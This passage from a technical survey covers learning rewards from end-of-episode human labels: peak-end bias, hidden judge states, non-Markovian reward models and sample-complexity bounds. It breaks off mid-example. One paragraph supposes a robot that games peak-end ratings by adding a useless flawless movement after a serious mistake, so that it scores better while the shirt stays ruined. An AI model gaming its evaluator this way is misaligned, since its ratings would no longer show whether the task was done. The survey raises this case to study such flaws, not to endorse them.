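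The models differ again if starting states vary or chance plays a role. A judge who goes by regret makes allowances for a badly crumpled shirt and does not blame the robot when the cloth happens to slip. But regret is still a sum over steps, and averaged over a policy's trajectories it satisfies

E[−regret(τ)] = V(π) − V(π⋆)

where V is the average return. The luck averages out, and V(π⋆) is the same whichever policy the robot follows. A learner that mistakes negative regret for return therefore still ranks policies correctly under the summed-reward goal, as long as its model allows a separate reward for each state, action and step number. For labels on whole episodes, the peak-end rule is a more serious problem than regret, because it contradicts the assumption that people add at all.

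### Changing how people judge

Researchers can also try to get people to follow the preference model, rather than changing the model to fit people. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested three ways of doing this in a similar delivery game. The first displayed each clip's partial return or regret next to it, which requires knowing the true rewards. The second taught people to calculate one of these quantities. The third changed only the question, from the control group's "Which path do you prefer?" to either "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

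The table shows whether people's answers moved towards the intended model, compared with a control group.

| Intervention | People per group | Towards partial return | Towards regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displaying the quantity | 39 to 43 | yes, p < 0.01 | yes, p < 0.01 |
| Teaching people to calculate it | 10 | yes, p < 0.01 | yes, p < 0.01 |
| Teaching it in one game, testing in another | 10 | yes, p < 0.01 | no |
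| Changing the question | 9 | yes, p < 0.05 | slightly, not significant |

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues describe the effect of the question as relatively small. Their tests also treat each answer as a separate observation, although the answers in most groups came from only nine or ten people, so the p-values are probably too low.

Training in regret did not bring people's answers closer to the regret model in the new game, perhaps because calculating regret is tiring. There was also less room for improvement, because even untrained people's answers fitted the regret model better than the answers of people trained in partial return fitted the partial return model.

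In most conditions, the interventions also led to better learned rewards. The clearest exception was when people were taught to calculate partial return and tested in the same game. Their answers moved closer to the partial return model, but the learned policies got worse. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the identifiability problems of partial return, meaning that even preferences that match the model may not contain enough information to identify the reward.

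A further experiment added tunnels that sent the van to a random place, so that a good decision could have a bad outcome. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues asked one group, "Which path do you prefer to start with?", to get them to judge the clips by how much the van's prospects had changed, including by luck. The answers instead moved significantly towards regret, which ignores luck. Small changes in wording can therefore change people's answers, but not always as intended. For an end label, the equivalent choice might be whether to ask if the robot folded the shirt well or if the shirt is well folded.

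#### Looping the clips

Another way to reduce bias is to let clips loop with no time limit, so that raters can rewatch the early steps before they answer. This should help with mistakes they would otherwise miss or forget. It may also make the ending less prominent, because the last frame leads straight back to the first.

Forgetting is only part of the problem. Most students in the cold-water experiment remembered which trial was longer but didn't use this knowledge. Kahneman and colleagues therefore attribute duration neglect to attention rather than memory. The people who compared 2-5-8 with 2-5-8-4 had only a few numbers to remember, but still preferred the series with more discomfort. Looping also suits clips of one or two seconds better than whole episodes. If folding a shirt takes 200 seconds, watching it three times takes ten minutes, and few raters are likely to do that for hundreds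 of shirts.

### Judgements that change before a correction

When a person supervising a robot steps in to correct it, they show when its behaviour became unacceptable, which a label given at the end does not. In *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) used 876 corrections from 120 people who had watched a robot arm pick up and place objects. They compared two accounts of how people's opinions develop before a correction. In the first, the robot's behaviour seems a little worse at every moment until the person steps in. In the second, inspired by the peak-end rule, it seems to improve up to a peak and then get worse.

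For each account, Wang and Fitzgerald trained a neural network to assign values to the robot's behaviour, with the values following the assumed pattern. The algorithm for the second account also had to estimate when the peak occurred, since nobody recorded it. They then tested how well they could use the values to identify the location the robot should have been aiming for and to predict the time left until the correction.

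| | Steady decline | Peak and drop |
|---|---|---|
| Mismatch between inferred and true goal (KL divergence) | 0.159 | 0.239 |
| Average error in predicting the time of correction | 0.94 seconds | 1.11 seconds |

The steady-decline account did better on both tests. The two accounts' 95% confidence intervals are clearly separate for the timing of the correction but overlap slightly for the goal. When Wang and Fitzgerald shuffled the values in time, both accounts predicted the timing less well, so the order of the values carries information about it.

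These results don't refute the peak-end rule, which describes how much each moment counts in an overall judgement, not how opinions change from moment to moment. The data also include only episodes in which someone stepped in, so people's opinions had to fall at some point. Opinions may well rise in episodes where nobody steps in. The simpler account may also have done better partly because its algorithm didn't have to guess when the peak occurred.

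### From short clips to whole episodes

The delivery van experiments show that people who compare short clips care about more than the rewards within them. But the participants compared clips of a simple game whose rewards they had just learned. A person who labels a whole trajectory after it ends sees the outcome, has no second trajectory for comparison, and may never have thought about what each step is worth.

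There is much less evidence on absolute labels for whole episodes. Research on the peak-end rule uses absolute ratings of complete experiences, but mostly of people's own pleasure or pain. Someone checking a folded shirt may reasonably give the ending most of the weight, because the finished shirt is what matters. The R4 user study collected absolute ratings of simulated robots, but from only eight people. It examined the resulting policies, not how each rating depended on the moments within a clip.

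A direct test would show raters whole episodes that contain the same mistakes in different orders and lead to equally good results. If people add up the steps with equal weights, the order should make no difference on average. Under the peak-end rule, ratings should be higher when the last mistake is mild. The test could also add a small mistake to the middle of an episode that already contains a serious one. This should lower the rating only if people add up the steps.

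## Judges whose state of mind changes during the episode

A judge who follows the peak-end rule has to remember the worst mistake so far, and the effect of a new mistake depends on that memory. A model can represent this by letting the value of each step depend on a hidden judge state, an unobserved condition of the person that changes during the episode. This state might be a memory, a mood or confidence in the robot.

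### Step rewards that depend on a hidden state

Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, write the return as

R(τ) = Σₜ r(sₜ, aₜ, hₜ), where hₜ = δ(hₜ₋₁, sₜ, aₜ)

The hidden state h starts at a fixed value h₀, and the rule δ updates it at every step. The learner receives trajectories and their total scores, and has to estimate r, δ and h₀. If h never changes, this is the ordinary sum model.

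The formula can reproduce the peak-end rule. Take the episode with mistakes of severity 2, 5, 8 and 4, and let h record the worst mistake so far and how the judge's overall opinion has just changed:

| Severity of the mistake | Worst so far | Opinion if the episode ended here | Value of the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | −2 | −2 |
| 5 | 5 | −5 | −3 |
| 8 | 8 | −8 | −3 |
| 4 | 8 | −6 | +2 |

The values add up to −6, the score that the peak-end rule gives. The mistake of severity 4 is worth +2 here because a milder ending softens the judge's opinion. The same mistake would be worth −4 at the start of an episode.

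The same trick works for any judge. If h records the entire history, the formula can fit every possible set of scores, so it makes predictions only when h is limited. Early and colleagues limit h to two numbers in their experiments.

The hidden state can also be a fact about the world that the person sees but the robot's state omits, such as whether the shirt has been on the floor. The mathematics is the same, and in both cases h can respond to events but must not influence them. A supervisor who grows impatient and grabs the robot's arm violates this assumption. The hidden state also resets to h₀ at the start of each episode, so the model doesn't cover a judge who gets more tired with every shirt.

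### Labelled bags of unlabelled items

Early and colleagues point out that this is a case of multiple instance learning, in which labels are given to bags of items rather than to individual items. Here each bag is a trajectory and the items are its steps, whose order matters. This connection led them to compare four neural networks, all trained to minimise the squared error of the predicted return.

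The first assigns each step a reward based on that step alone and adds up the rewards, as in the sum model. The other three use an LSTM (long short-term memory), a network that reads a sequence one item at a time and carries a list of numbers forward as its memory. The whole-episode LSTM predicts the return from the final memory. To get a reward for each step, Early and colleagues compute a prediction after every step and take the difference between successive predictions. The stepwise LSTM instead computes a reward from the memory at each step and adds up the rewards, so training acts on those rewards directly. The last network adds a skip connection, which passes the current step straight to the part that computes the reward, so the memory only has to store the past.

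### Five tasks with a hidden state

Early and colleagues tested the networks on five simulated tasks. In four of them, an agent moves around a square for 100 steps and earns rewards in a treasure zone, but the state contains only its position:

- In Timer, each step in the zone costs a point during the first 50 steps and earns a point afterwards.
- In Moving, the zone slides from side to side.
- In Key, the zone pays nothing until the agent has picked up a key elsewhere.
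- In Charger, the payment grows with the time the agent has spent in a charging area.

The fifth task is a version of Lunar Lander, a standard test problem. A spacecraft must spend 50 steps on its landing pad, then take off and hover.

For each of the first four tasks, the networks learned from 5,000 trajectories of random movements, selected to include a wide range of outcomes. The results for Key show the differences between the networks:

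| Network | Mean squared error of the return | Mean squared error of the step rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Independent steps | 7.76 | 0.011 |
| Whole-episode LSTM | 0.36 | 0.010 |
| Stepwise LSTM | 0.49 | 0.002 |
| Stepwise LSTM with skip connection | 0.39 | 0.001 |

The network without memory is typically off by almost 3 points per episode, because it must give the treasure zone the same value with and without the key. The three LSTMs predict returns about equally well, given the variation between runs. But the whole-episode LSTM assigns rewards to steps almost as badly as the network without memory. It is trained only on its final prediction, so its earlier ones can be wrong.

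Early and colleagues then trained agents on the learned rewards, giving each agent the LSTM's current memory as part of its state so that the rewards were Markovian for the agent. The network with the skip connection produced the best agents. On Timer and Lunar Lander, they outperformed agents that received the true rewards and the true hidden state, possibly because the learned rewards and hidden states were easier to learn from. In Lunar Lander, the skip-connection agents earned up to about 200 points for hovering, while agents trained with the other two LSTMs almost never hovered.

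The setting was favourable, partly because Early and colleagues knew in advance that two numbers were enough for the hidden state. For Lunar Lander, they also report reconstruction errors only for the best five of ten networks of each type, because many of the others got stuck early in training. They picked these five by comparing the predicted step rewards with the true ones, which nobody could do with a human judge.

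The scores also came from a program that computed the exact return. To imitate human error, Early and colleagues swapped some of the scores between trajectories. Except when predicting step rewards in Timer, the network with the skip connection did better than the memoryless one did with perfect scores until at least 30% of the scores were swapped. But random swaps resemble clerical errors more than errors of judgement, and the test did not cover errors that depend on what happened in the episode.

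### Hidden states and human comparisons

Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, trained the LSTM of Early and colleagues on human judgements, although these were comparisons of segments rather than scores for whole episodes. They also proposed a model of their own, in which the value of a segment is

Σₜ wₜ·rₜ

A transformer computes a reward rₜ and a weight wₜ for each step. The reward depends on everything up to step t, while the weight depends on the whole segment, including later steps. The weights add up to 1. If half the weight falls on the worst moment and half on the last, the weighting matches the peak-end rule.

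The table shows how well agents performed after training on each kind of learned reward. For the mazes and the walking robots, 100 is expert level, and for the robot arm the numbers are success rates in percent. Each number is an average over four datasets, with eight runs per dataset.

| | True reward | Independent steps | LSTM | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot in a maze | 58.8 | 20.2 | 24.3 | 49.4 |
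| Hopping and walking robots | 84.4 | 62.4 | 71.0 | 83.7 |
| Robot arm | 78.6 | 72.8 | 68.7 | 74.7 |

The LSTM did far better than the memoryless model in the synthetic tests, but here its advantage is small or absent. Its lead on hopping and walking comes from a single dataset on which both models' results varied enormously between runs. The weighted sum did much better in the mazes, but the comparison doesn't show whether this was due to the history-dependent rewards, the weights or the transformer itself. Kim and colleagues also trained the agents on rₜ alone, without the weights.

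The researchers made all the human judgements themselves, knowing what they were testing. Still, they often disagreed with a program that preferred the segment with the higher true reward. In one maze example, the person considered which way the robot was heading, which the program ignored. On some tasks, the simpler models did worse with human judgements than with the program's, so success with synthetic labels may not carry over to human ones.

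### A general framework

Kausik and colleagues study hidden judge states theoretically. They call their framework reinforcement learning with partially observed reward-states, and illustrate it with a person reading text from a language model, whose reaction shifts as the text goes on:

| Component | In the example |
|---|---|
| States and actions | the text so far and the next token (a word or part of one) |
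| Transition probabilities | how the text changes with each token |
| Hidden states | happy, frustrated or amused, or a number from 0 to 1 for the reader's confidence that the text is becoming a coherent answer |
| Generator of hidden states | the chance of each mood, given the text and all earlier moods |
| Reward | the reader's satisfaction, given the text, the mood and the latest token |
| Feedback times | the steps at which the reader responds |
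| Feedback rule | the chance of a "good", given the reader's satisfaction |

Unlike the rule δ of Early and colleagues, the generator can be random and use the entire history. Rewards count only at the feedback times, so if the only label is given at the end of the episode, all the reward comes at the last step. The hidden state then has to carry everything from earlier steps that affects the judgement.

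The earlier models are special cases of this framework. The linear model is the case where the final hidden state is w·φ(τ), the reward equals that state, and the label is the reward plus noise. The logistic model fits in two ways. If the reward is w·φ(τ) and the feedback rule applies the logistic function, the learner maximises hidden reward, as in the work of Du and colleagues. If the reward is σ(w·φ(τ)) and the label's average equals the reward, the learner maximises approval, as in the work of Chatterji and colleagues. With only one possible hidden state, the framework reduces to ordinary reinforcement learning.

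The framework helps more when the state leaves out the past, as with the shirt that has been on the floor, than it does with the reader. In the reader example, the state is the whole text so far, which already contains the history, so a mood that depends only on the text is a function of the state. The difficulty there is the number of states, since even a vocabulary of 1,000 tokens gives 10⁶⁰ texts of 20 tokens.

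### Averaging out the hidden state

No one observes the moods, so the learner can't estimate how one leads to the next. Kausik and colleagues prove that it doesn't need to, because the distribution of the current mood given the visible history is enough to compute a policy's value.

Suppose a judge who sees the robot drop a shirt becomes annoyed with probability 0.6. A calm judge values the folded shirt at 3 and an annoyed one at 1, so after a drop the average is 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.8. A judge who always assigns 1.8 to a shirt folded after a drop would give each policy the same expected value as the first judge does, because the robot can't see the judge's mood and can respond only to events they both saw.

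This result holds for the values of policies but not for verdicts. With logistic verdicts, the moody judge approves 0.4 × σ(3) + 0.6 × σ(1) = 82% of these shirts, while the judge with a constant value of 1.8 approves 86%. A learner that assumes a constant value would infer from the 82% that the shirt is worth 1.5 instead of 1.8. This error is harmless under the approval goal, because the learner only needs to predict the approval rate, but under the hidden-reward goal it matters, and more verdicts would not correct it.

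Kausik and colleagues avoid this problem in their main results by assuming that a deterministic function, which they call a decoder, maps the visible history to the hidden state. The learner is given a class of functions that contains the decoder, but not the decoder itself, and likewise for the reward. Two judges who see the same episode may still give different verdicts, but only because the feedback rule is random. The assumption rules out a judge who arrives in a bad mood for reasons unrelated to the episode.

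### Why this is not an ordinary partially observed problem

In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the standard model of hidden information, the agent has to infer the state of the world from incomplete observations, as a robot does when it can't see the underside of a shirt. In the framework of Kausik and colleagues, the robot sees the complete state of the world, and only the judge's state of mind is hidden.

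Results about POMDPs don't apply to these judges, for two reasons. First, in a POMDP, the next state, including its hidden part, depends only on the current state and the action, whereas a judge's mood may depend on the whole episode. Second, even if the mood depends only on the previous mood and the latest step, there may be far more hidden states than observations. Kausik and colleagues knew of only one guarantee for POMDPs of that kind, and it assumes that the agent sees its rewards and that they don't depend on the hidden state.

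### Two optimistic algorithms

The decoder and the reward function together make up a single function f, which turns a visible history into a reward. The first algorithm, POR-UCRL, learns f and the transition probabilities separately. In each episode, it

1. estimates the transition probabilities from observed frequencies, and keeps every set of probabilities close enough to the estimate;
2. finds the f that minimises Σᵢ (σ(f(τᵢ)) − yᵢ)², where σ is the feedback curve and the yᵢ are the labels so far, and keeps every f whose predictions for past trajectories are close enough to those of the best fit;
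3. plays the policy with the highest value under any combination of the remaining probabilities and functions.

With one end label per episode, the regret over N episodes is at most of order

[S√(HA) + √(d_E·d_C)]·√N

The first term comes from learning the transitions and the second from learning f. d_C is the logarithm of the number of functions needed to approximate every f in the class. d_E, called the eluder dimension, is roughly the length of the longest series of trajectories in which a function that fits all the earlier ones can still be wrong about the next. For a linear or logistic model with d features, both are about d. The full version of the bound also multiplies the second term by the largest value of 1/slope on the feedback curve, so the flat ends of the curve are still a problem.

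The second algorithm, POR-UCBVI, uses a single best estimate and adds bonuses for uncertainty. A trajectory's bonus includes the largest difference in its reward between any two functions f that are still plausible. For 10 states, 5 actions, 20 steps and 5 features, the factor multiplying √N is about 250, compared with 105 for POR-UCRL.

The bonuses have to be large enough for every policy at once, and a policy may use the whole history. The usual proof technique introduces a factor that depends on the logarithm of the number of cases. In the example, this logarithm is more than 10³⁴ for policies but only 78 for trajectories. Kausik and colleagues therefore prove that the bonus for f is large enough for every trajectory. This covers all policies because a policy's value is an average over trajectories.

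### Treating the whole history as the state

Including the whole history in the state would make the reward Markovian, but the regret bound would then grow exponentially with the horizon. In the same example, there are about 2 × 10³³ possible histories by the last step. After 1,000 episodes, the robot has almost certainly never seen the same long history twice, so it can't estimate what an action leads to after any particular one.

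But the cloth's next state depends only on its current state and the action, so POR-UCRL can combine the observations from all histories that end in the same state. There are only 50 state-action pairs, and 1,000 episodes give an average of 400 visits to each.

The judge does have a memory, so this shortcut doesn't work for the reward. Whether f is easy to learn depends on the class of possible functions. A short list of features keeps d_E and d_C small, while a class containing every function of the trajectory makes d_E roughly as large as the number of trajectories. A class with a small d_C can still be hard to learn. For example, the combination-lock judge has 5²⁰ possible action sequences, which makes d_C about 32 but d_E about 10¹⁴.

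A hidden state with few possible values makes planning easier, as the running total did in the gamble. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards* (2024) uses this kind of structure to learn from demonstrations. It infers a small machine with a fixed number of internal states, a table of how those states change, and a table of rewards. The demonstrations have to include the relevant history, because a list of the expert's action in each environment state would not show what the expert remembered.

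### Part of what people value, or a bias?

Remembering a key in a game is clearly part of the task, while an overall rating that depends too much on the last few seconds looks like a bias. The models above treat both the same way. Kausik and colleagues define a policy's value as the person's satisfaction, including the effect of mood, and argue that ignoring hidden states is bad for alignment. Since alignment means getting systems to do what people want, the argument holds only if the person would want the hidden state to count.

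Early and colleagues leave open whether an agent should maximise ratings with or without the bias, but they hold that the model must include it either way. A robot that maximises peak-end ratings would have a strong incentive to follow a mistake with a flawless movement, even a useless one. After a mistake of severity 8, for example, smoothing a sleeve that is already smooth would raise the rating from −8 to −4, even though the shirt is still ruined.

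Once a model has learned the hidden state, an engineer can remove its effect by holding h at its starting value. For an annoyed judge, this gives the score a calm judge would have given. In the Key task, however, the model then scores the agent as if it never had the key, so the treasure is always worth nothing. Someone therefore has to decide which parts of the hidden state to remove.

Labels given at the end of an episode can't show whether a deduction reflects the judge's values or only their mood. Suppose two judges both deduct 2 points if the robot has dropped the shirt. The first cares about hygiene, while the second is just annoyed and would consider the deduction unfair on reflection. They label every trajectory identically, but their labels should lead to different policies. Suppose a loose grip drops 80% of shirts, and a tight grip drops none but leaves a crease, for which both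 judges deduct 1 point. The robot should use the tight grip for the first judge, because the loose grip loses 1.6 points on average, and the loose grip for the second, because the deduction for dropping the shirt shouldn't count.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a general version of this for learning from people's actions. They model a person as a reward function and a planner, the possibly irrational process that turns rewards into actions. Any behaviour is compatible with any reward function, given a suitable planner. Someone who always takes the stairs may like stairs and plan well, hate stairs and plan as badly as possible, or have no preferences and climb them regardless. The same reasoning applies to labels if we replace the planner with the process that turns a person's values into a rating.

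Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that absurd explanations like these are among the simplest, and that a reasonable explanation always has a counterpart of similar complexity with the opposite reward function. This part of their argument is less formal, because simplicity depends on the programming language used to measure it. They conclude that the learner needs normative assumptions that can't be derived from observations alone.

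One such assumption might be that a judge who only reads that the shirt fell, without having watched the episode, isn't annoyed. If that judge also deducts 2 points, the deduction probably reflects a concern for hygiene. Another option is to ask the original judges the next day whether the drop should count. This assumes that people's considered opinions reflect their values better than their first reactions do.

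## What is lost when each episode gets only one label

In an episode of H steps, a judge who scored every step would give the learner H numbers instead of one. A learner with only end labels may need more episodes to find an equally good policy, even if the judge's mood never changes and the judge adds up the step scores. The number of extra episodes depends on whether the learner has to use recorded episodes or can collect its own, and most of all on the rule that combines the steps into a label.

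### Two kinds of coverage

Suppose a company has a log of n episodes in which a robot folded shirts under a policy μ. The log contains every state and action but only one score per episode, and the company can't collect more data. The goal is to learn a better policy than μ, which requires predicting from the log what would happen if the robot behaved differently. This works only if the log has good coverage, meaning that it includes enough of what the new policy would do.

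State-action coverage compares how often the new policy π and the old policy μ visit each pair of state and action:

C(π) = the largest value, over all steps h and pairs (s, a), of P(π visits (s, a) at step h) / P(μ visits (s, a) at step h)

Trajectory coverage makes the same comparison for whole trajectories:

C_traj(π) = the largest value, over all trajectories τ, of P(π produces τ) / P(μ produces τ)

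Both equal 1 if the policies are the same, and larger numbers mean worse coverage.

Suppose a task has one state per step and two actions, left and right. At every step, μ chooses between them with equal probability, while π always chooses left. Since μ goes left half the time, C(π) is 2 for any episode length. But μ produces the complete trajectory of π only once in 2^H episodes on average, so C_traj(π) is 1,024 for 10 steps and about a million for 20. C(π) is never larger than C_traj(π), because every visit to a state-action pair is part of some trajectory.

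With step labels, good state-action coverage is enough, because the learner can estimate the reward of each state-action pair separately, whichever trajectories the visits came from. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that it is also enough with end labels, provided that each label is the sum of the step rewards. In that case, even though each label belongs to a whole trajectory, the learner doesn't need good trajectory coverage, which logs of long episodes almost never have.

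### Regression on recorded totals

Their method converts a log of totals into a log of step rewards:

1. Split the log in half.
2. From a class of candidate reward functions, choose the function r̂ whose predicted totals have the smallest squared error on one half.
3. Fill in r̂(s, a) as the reward for every step of the other half.
4. Run any algorithm that learns from recorded step rewards.

Jia and colleagues assume that the recorded totals are exact and lie between 0 and 1. With m candidate reward functions, the error in the predicted value of any policy π is then, with high probability, at most of order

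H^(3/2) · √(C(π) · log m / n)

In the coin-tossing example with 20 steps, C(π) contributes a factor of 2 under the square root, where C_traj(π) would contribute a million.

The algorithm in the last step may return any policy, and r̂ has to be accurate for whichever one it returns. The guarantee therefore requires good coverage of every policy the algorithm might choose. Jia and colleagues also give a more cautious version that fits a separate reward function for each candidate policy and requires good coverage only of the best policy.

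### Why the errors cannot hide

Regression keeps the errors in episode totals small, but the errors at individual steps could be large and cancel out. If r̂ is 5 too high at one step and 5 too low at another, the total is still right. A new policy might combine the steps differently, so that the errors no longer cancel.

The change-of-measure lemma of Jia and colleagues limits how much damage this can do. Let f(τ) be the error in the predicted total of trajectory τ. Then, up to a constant,

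(average of |f(τ)| under π)² ≤ H³ · C(π) · (average of f(τ)² under μ)

Suppose every episode passes through the same state halfway, a shirt lying flat. The robot has two ways of getting there, for which r̂ has errors of +5 and +3, and two ways of finishing, for which it has errors of −5 and −3. If the log contained only the combinations +5 with −5 and +3 with −3, every total would be right, but the prediction for a policy that combines +5 with −3 would be off by 2. However, μ is memoryless and the cloth's next state depends only on its current state and the action, so how the robot reached the flat shirt doesn't affect how it finishes. The log therefore contains all four combinations, and the regression penalises r̂ for the two that don't add up to zero. The errors can cancel throughout the log only if every route to the flat shirt has the same error and every continuation has the opposite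 error, in which case they also cancel under π.

Large errors may remain in states that μ rarely visits, but they have a limited effect on π's value because π visits each of these states at most C(π) times as often as μ does. The earlier log of xxy, xyz and yzz left the score of xzz open. A memoryless policy choosing among three actions in a single state can't produce only those three trajectories, because it would eventually produce xzz as well.

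The argument fails if the recorded policy has memory. For example, a human operator could choose how to finish based on how the shirt came to lie flat, and so produce only the two matching combinations. C(π) would still be 2, but no amount of this operator's data would be enough to detect the error.

The lemma also gives no improvement if the state contains the whole history. Each pair at the last step then belongs to exactly one trajectory, so the two kinds of coverage are the same. Jia and colleagues point out that this is essentially the case for a language model that writes one token at a time. Adding the history to the state to make a reward Markovian creates the same problem.

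*Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization* (2025) gives a much simpler proof of a stronger lemma. The lemma reduces the factor H³ to H for the average error, the error that matters for a policy's value. The regression therefore needs H² times fewer trajectories.

### OPAC: learning cautiously from a fixed log

Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, use the stronger lemma to work out how the number of trajectories depends on the horizon. They allow noisy totals, as long as the noise averages out to zero. Their algorithm, OPAC (outcome-based pessimistic actor-critic), improves a policy π over many rounds. In each round it chooses a reward function r together with a function f, which estimates the return from each state and action onwards. It picks the pair that minimises

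(advantage of π over the recorded actions, according to f) + β · (inconsistency between f and r) + β · (squared error of r on the recorded totals)

The inconsistency measures how far f at one step is from r at that step plus f at the next. β determines how closely f and r have to fit the log. OPAC then multiplies the probability of each action by exp(f(s, a)/η), where η controls the size of the change, and rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. After the last round, it picks a policy at random from all the rounds.

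Because OPAC minimises the advantage of π, it evaluates π under the least favourable explanation that still fits the log. Suppose the log contains only three episodes with fast pulling, and all three have high scores. One explanation is that fast pulling is good, and another is that the robot happened to grasp the shirt well each time. OPAC uses the second explanation to evaluate a policy that pulls fast, so it won't recommend fast pulling based on only three episodes. The optimistic algorithms in earlier sections use the most favourable explanation, which makes sense because they can try fast pulling and find out whether it works, while a learner with a fixed log can't.

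With step rewards between 0 and 1, OPAC finds a policy within ε of the best from about H⁴·C(π⋆)/ε² trajectories, where π⋆ is the best policy. The log only has to cover π⋆ well. The guarantee assumes that the candidate functions can represent the true rewards and the relevant values, and it doesn't bound the computing time.

Returns lie between 0 and 1 in Jia and colleagues' result but can reach H in Ren and Xie's, so we have to put both on the same scale to compare them. An error of ε on the larger scale is an error of ε/H on the smaller one, so converting Jia and colleagues' result to the larger scale multiplies the number of trajectories by H². The table leaves out logarithms.

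| Recorded data | Returns from 0 to 1 | Returns from 0 to H |
|---|---|---|
| Step labels, lower bound | H/ε² | H³/ε² |
| End labels, lower bound | H²/ε² | H⁴/ε² |
| End labels, OPAC | H²·C/ε² | H⁴·C/ε² |
| End labels, regression of Jia and colleagues | H³·C/ε² | H⁵·C/ε² |

The comparison is slightly unfair to Jia and colleagues, because their assumptions allow a single step to carry the whole return.

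### Where the extra factor comes from

Ren and Xie prove the lower bound for end labels with a simple problem. The robot goes through a chain of H steps with one state and two actions each, so it has no transitions to learn. At every step, one action is worth slightly more than the other. The log comes from a policy that picks each action with probability 1/2, so C(π) is at most 2 for every policy.

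Suppose the chain has ten steps, and at each step the better action is worth 0.55 and the worse one 0.45. The best policy has a return of 5.5, and choosing actions by coin toss gives an average return of 5. Each episode's label is either 0 or 10, and the chance of a 10 is the return divided by 10, so the average label equals the return. To find the better action at step three, the learner can compare the average label of episodes in which the robot went left at that step with the average label of those in which it went right. The true difference is 0.1, but single labels have a standard deviation of about 5. After n episodes, the standard error of the estimated difference is 10/√n, so the learner needs 40,000 episodes to reduce it to 0.05.

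Other kinds of feedback on the same chain require far fewer episodes for the same precision. In the last column, the gap between the actions shrinks with ε, the error allowed over the whole episode.

| Feedback | Standard deviation | Episodes for H = 10 | Growth with H |
|---|---|---|---|
| a 0 or 1 for each step | 0.5 per step | 400 | H²/ε² |
| the sum of these ten numbers | 1.6 | 4,000 | H³/ε² |
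| a single 0 or 10 | 5 | 40,000 | H⁴/ε² |

Ren and Xie attribute the extra factor of H in their bound to compressing H rewards into one label. In this example, replacing the step labels with their sum adds one factor of H, and replacing the sum with a single 0 or 10 adds another because that label is much noisier. The lower bounds of H³ and H⁴ differ by only one factor. The H³ bound for step labels must come from harder problems, since the chain needs only H²/ε² with such labels.

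Zhang, Chen and colleagues showed that learning from totals loses almost nothing in the long run, but they assumed the less noisy kind of label, a sum with independent noise at each step. The noisier kind is just as relevant to human feedback, because a label of 0 or 10 is a verdict of "bad" or "good" in which the chance of "good" is proportional to the return. If the totals were exact, little more than ten random episodes would determine the better action at every step.

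The upper and lower bounds for end labels also match less closely than they appear to in the table. OPAC's bound leaves out a factor of log m, where m is the number of candidate reward functions. The chain has 2^H candidates, one for each combination of better actions, so log m is about 0.7H. Including it makes OPAC's guarantee for the chain grow like H⁵/ε². The simple comparison of averages needs only about H⁴/ε², so the lower bound correctly describes how hard the chain is.

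### Recorded comparisons

OPAC also works with comparisons of recorded trajectories. The learner fits the reward function with the Bradley-Terry formula instead of squared errors, and the rest of the algorithm is unchanged. Ren and Xie write the chance of preferring τ₁ to τ₂ as σ(γ(R(τ₁) − R(τ₂))), where γ describes how sharply the judge distinguishes between returns. They conclude that the dependence on the horizon H stays the same up to constants, but those constants also depend on H.

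The main one multiplies the required number of trajectories by 1 + 1/α, where

α = ½γ² · (slope of σ at γH)

For 20 steps and γ = 1, 1/α is about a billion, because two returns can differ by up to 20 and the logistic curve is almost flat there. A smaller γ avoids the flat part but makes every comparison noisier. Even with the best γ, 1/α is about 4.5H², or 1,800 for 20 steps, so the guarantee grows like H⁶ rather than H⁴. The bound allows for the worst case, though. Most pairs of recorded trajectories have returns that differ by much less than 20, and comparing them is more informative.

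Jia and colleagues obtain a similar factor, which grows exponentially with the range of possible returns. They consider it a fundamental property of the Bradley-Terry model rather than a weakness of their proof.

### Exploring with end labels

A learner that collects its own episodes doesn't depend on someone else's log, but it has to find out what is worth trying. In *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) measure how hard this is by the coverability, C_cov. This is the value of C(π) for the policy covered worst by the best possible log, which is the one that covers all policies as evenly as possible. In a task with S states and A actions, C_cov is at most SA, because a log that contains every state-action pair equally often achieves this bound.

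Their algorithm chooses a reward function r and a value function f in every round, as OPAC does, but it looks for the pair with the highest predicted return that still fits the data:

maximise λ · (predicted return from the start) − (inconsistency between f and r) − (squared error of r on the totals)

Here λ sets the degree of optimism. The learner then plays H episodes. In episode h, it follows the policy that f recommends for the first h steps and a fixed reference policy for the rest. The episodes that switch after step h and after step h − 1 use the same policies except at step h, so the difference between their average totals depends on the choice made at that step. This difference provides some of the information that step labels would have given.

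This algorithm has the bound mentioned earlier of about C·H³/ε² episodes, where C is the coverability and returns lie between 0 and 1. Function classes with d parameters add a factor of d, and if returns range from 0 to H instead, the bound becomes C·d·H⁵/ε². Chen and colleagues estimate that learning from end labels takes about H times as many episodes as GOLF, an existing algorithm that uses step rewards. They obtain a similar bound for comparisons by comparing each trajectory with one from the reference policy, though its constants again depend on how sharply the judge distinguishes between returns.

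The computation is hard, because measuring the inconsistency between f and r takes an optimisation of its own inside the main one. If the transitions are deterministic, the learner can do without r. The reward for a step is then exactly the value of the chosen action minus the value of the next state, so a value function alone predicts the total of every trajectory:

predicted total = Σₕ [f(sₕ, aₕ) − max over a of f(sₕ₊₁, a)]

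The learner fits these predictions to the labels and needs only one episode per round. On the scale from 0 to 1, the bound for this version grows like H⁴/ε² instead of H³/ε², and it uses a slightly different measure of coverability.

### Why the learner should not settle on a reward function first

It would be simpler to fit a reward function to the totals and then explore as if it were correct. Chen and colleagues show with a two-step example that this can fail forever. The learner has two candidate reward functions, and only the choice between left and right at the second step matters:

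| | True rewards | False rewards |
|---|---|---|
| First step | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| Second step, left | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| Second step, right | 0.19 | 0.39 |
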